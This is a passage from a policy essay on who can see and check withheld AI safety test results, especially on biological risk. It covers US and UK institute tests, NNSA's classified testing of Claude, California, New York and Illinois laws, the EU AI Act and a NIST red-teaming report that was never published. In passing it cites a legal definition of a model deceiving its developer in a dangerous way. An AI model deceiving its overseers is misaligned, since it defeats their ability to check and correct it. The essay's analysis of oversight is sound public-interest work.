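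The two institutes later published joint reports on named models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. The American institute's biology tests included a public set of questions about laboratory research, so outsiders could repeat that part. In both reports, the institutes warned that their testers had limited time and resources.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the American agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer. The institute and the companies therefore chose to publish, and could choose not to next time. The institutes also have the same reason as private reviewers to avoid offending a developer.

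### Why nuclear secrecy is hard to copy

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Its specialists question Claude in a classified setting and give the company general findings and advice. Anthropic does not publish the results. In August 2025 the company described a filter it had built with the help of the NNSA, which supplied a list of warning signs that people without access to weapons secrets could use. In early tests on artificial conversations, the filter sorted about 96 per cent correctly.

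In these tests, NNSA staff know more than the company about which answers would help someone build a weapon, so they do not need a consultancy to write the answer key. They also have no commercial stake in the model. The public learns almost nothing, but an official who wants to check Anthropic's claims about nuclear weapons can ask a government agency that has seen the evidence.

The NNSA can work this way because nuclear weapons have their own secrecy law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies from the moment someone writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Energy Department issues the clearances people need to see it.

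The government tested this rule in court in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule could bind a private citizen in this way.

Biology has no such law. Under the order that has governed ordinary classification since 2009, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order allows officials to classify information about weapons of mass destruction, but forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Anthropic paid for Gryphon's tests, so the government could not simply have declared the results secret. Similarly,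 the advisory board that read the bird-flu papers in 2011 could only recommend that the journals leave passages out.

Most of the underlying knowledge is also in journals and textbooks, where doctors and vaccine developers need it. A "born secret" rule for dangerous biology would put virologists at risk of breaking the law when they wrote up their work and keep information from health agencies abroad. Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to judge a model's answers, since many of them work at universities and many are not American citizens.

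A narrower arrangement could work under existing rules. The 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. Gryphon's rubric fits that description well. A federal agency that commissioned such a rubric could classify it and clear a small group of biologists to use it, while the published science stayed unclassified. The agency would then have to decide how much of the result to release, which the order does not settle.

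### State laws on redaction and false claims

California was the first state to regulate how a developer of the largest models withholds evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Four provisions affect claims about biological risk:

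- When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Developers may redact what they must to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.
- They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.
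- They must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

Unlike Anthropic's own policy, the law allows redactions only for a fixed list of reasons, and its requirement to justify them is firmer. But the law gives no official a routine right to read the unredacted text. The Attorney General would have to obtain that text through an investigation or a lawsuit, and would first need some reason to suspect that it contradicted the public version.

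On its face, the ban on false statements covers private briefings and testimony, because it is not limited to published documents. It covers false reassurance as well as false alarm. If it had applied to Anthropic in 2023, it would have covered both "likely small today" and the forecast of substantial risk, though the company could have defended both as reasonable judgements made in good faith. The law would not have covered Casagrande's statement that teams with a chatbot had planned "significantly better", because it binds developers and not their consultants.

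The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere. A developer therefore needs something like a comparison between its model and a search engine to know whether the model poses a catastrophic risk under the law, but it does not have to publish that comparison.

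Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay. As a hypothetical example, if a misleading reassurance earned a company $20 million by letting it release a model a month early, and the Attorney General had a one-in-five chance of proving the case, the expected fine would be at most $200,000 per violation. Bad publicity would probably deter the company more than the fine.

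State lawmakers had considered stronger measures. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, vetoed in 2024, would have given the Attorney General access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol. A version of SB 53 that an Assembly committee analysed in 2025 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. According to a later legislative analysis, amendments also lowered the $10 million maximum penalty and added confidentiality for assessments of models that a company uses internally.

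The same amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. Anthropic learned from an outside tip in 2026 that contractors were misusing its models, which suggests that excluding them was a mistake. The law's duty to report "critical safety incidents" would also not have exposed the eleven months without biological filters, because it covers only actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, and nobody has shown that either occurred.

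New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the act as first passed required developers to let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division see their unredacted safety protocols, and to hire an auditor every year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits both requirements and copies California's rules on redaction and false statements almost word for word.

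New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could later ask for fuller biological results without passing another law.

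### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported, and from 1 January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply. Capitol News Illinois also reported that New York required a single audit, but the final New York text does not, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits.

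Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company must let its auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but the law requires it to have one.

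The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied with a section of the law that includes the ban on false statements. If a company published a reassuring summary of its biological tests that the unredacted results contradicted, the auditor would have to treat that as a possible breach. The audit is therefore the closest thing in American law to a check on a claim like Anthropic's in 2023.

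The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of these models, but the law does not mention biology. The auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own published framework, so a company that promised only weak tests could pass by running them.

The state also sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials may ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that officials might obtain unredacted reports, but they gave officials no right to demand them. Penalties match New York's.

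### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can demand the withheld evidence under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets it require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must test for dangers and reduce them. The Act's recitals list chemical and biological weapons among these dangers.

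If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code. Under Article 101, a company that answers a demand with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

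For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. With the same one-in-five chance of proof as in the California example, the expected fine could reach $60 million, more than the $20 million the company stood to gain. Because the rule also covers "incomplete" information, a company that sent Brussels only its reassuring biological results could be fined even if every sentence it sent was true.

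The Commission must keep trade secrets and security information confidential, so the European public would not see the results either. The Commission itself receives them only if it requests them. EU law gives officials in Washington no right to the material, and no public case yet shows how thoroughly the AI Office would question a developer about biology.

### Federal rules since 2025

The US government now relies on voluntary cooperation. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with trusted partners such as infrastructure companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that models qualify through a classified process based on their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only in biology would therefore not qualify. According to CPO Magazine, officials had prepared an order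 with more compulsory elements and a window of up to 90 days, but the president dropped it in May after industry leaders lobbied against it.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would not be fined, but it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

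Congress might replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Keith reported on 2 December that states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

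The table shows who sees withheld evidence under each arrangement and who can punish a false claim. The federal law against knowingly false statements also applies whenever a company deals with a US agency.

| Arrangement | Position in December 2026 | Who sees the withheld evidence | Who can penalise a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Nobody now; formerly the Commerce Department | Nobody under the order now |
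| US and UK institutes | Voluntary | Institute staff, as far as companies allow | No special penalty |
| NNSA nuclear tests | Voluntary, classified | Cleared government staff | No special penalty |
| California SB 53 | In force | No outsider by right | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No outsider by right, unless the new office makes rules | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
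| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start 1 January 2028 | Private auditor; the state gets a redacted report | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission, on demand | Commission, up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, cyber only | Federal agencies | No special penalty |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors | Nobody |

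### When the government keeps the results

Officials who have the full evidence can still keep it from the public. In October 2024, NIST helped run a two-day exercise at a computer security conference near Washington, in which teams of researchers attacked several AI systems. Will Knight reported in WIRED in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had never published the finished report.

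Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said releasing similar work had been very difficult even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In *unofficial publication* (2025), on a Williams College website, a participant confirmed that the report never came out and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

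There is strong evidence that nobody published the report, but the explanation for this rests on unnamed sources and a participant's hint. The exercise was general and was not a test of biological knowledge. Some of the report may have been unsafe to publish because it described working attacks, but that would have justified removing passages, not withholding the whole report. A company that redacts a document under California's law must at least show where it removed text and give a reason. NIST did neither, and most people learned that the report existed only because someone talked to a journalist.

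A government also has an interest in what a test finds. In June 2026 Trump directed the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the government that would judge a model's dangers is also eager to use it. It can also be hostile to a developer. CPO Magazine reports that the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let its models control autonomous weapons. An administration in such a dispute might suppress a result that embarrassed a favoured supplier, or publicise one that hurt a critic.

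Classification makes either harder to detect. The executive branch grants and revokes clearances, so it largely chooses which outside scientists can see the evidence they would need to dispute its conclusions. A cleared biologist who thinks officials have misread a test may be unable to explain why without committing a crime.

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office and do not need a clearance. But most of them need cleared staff to interpret a technical file, and the executive branch usually controls what they receive. Members who do see a file may be unable to discuss it publicly. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. They found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leak. A legislator who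 had read classified results on chatbots and biology could be similarly unable to tell the public what they showed.

State legislators get less information. From 2027, California's emergency office will send them a yearly report on safety incidents, but the law requires the office to combine the incidents and remove the companies' names.

Congressional committees can subpoena a company's documents and read them behind closed doors, a power that would have been useful in 2023. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies after the Democrats won both chambers that month. A committee that obtained a developer's biological results could hire its own specialists and publish their judgement of the company's claim without publishing the questions. Committee members would have party interests,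 so the specialists' report would be more credible if both parties had agreed on who should write it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already reviews secret weapons programmes. Staff with security clearances read the files, and the office often publishes a version of its report without the classified details. It could do the same for federal tests of AI models, including any that an agency shelved. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government test certain powerful open models before release and publish the results as far as possible. No federal rule requires this, and Trump's 2026 order set up a classified process for deciding which models qualify for review.
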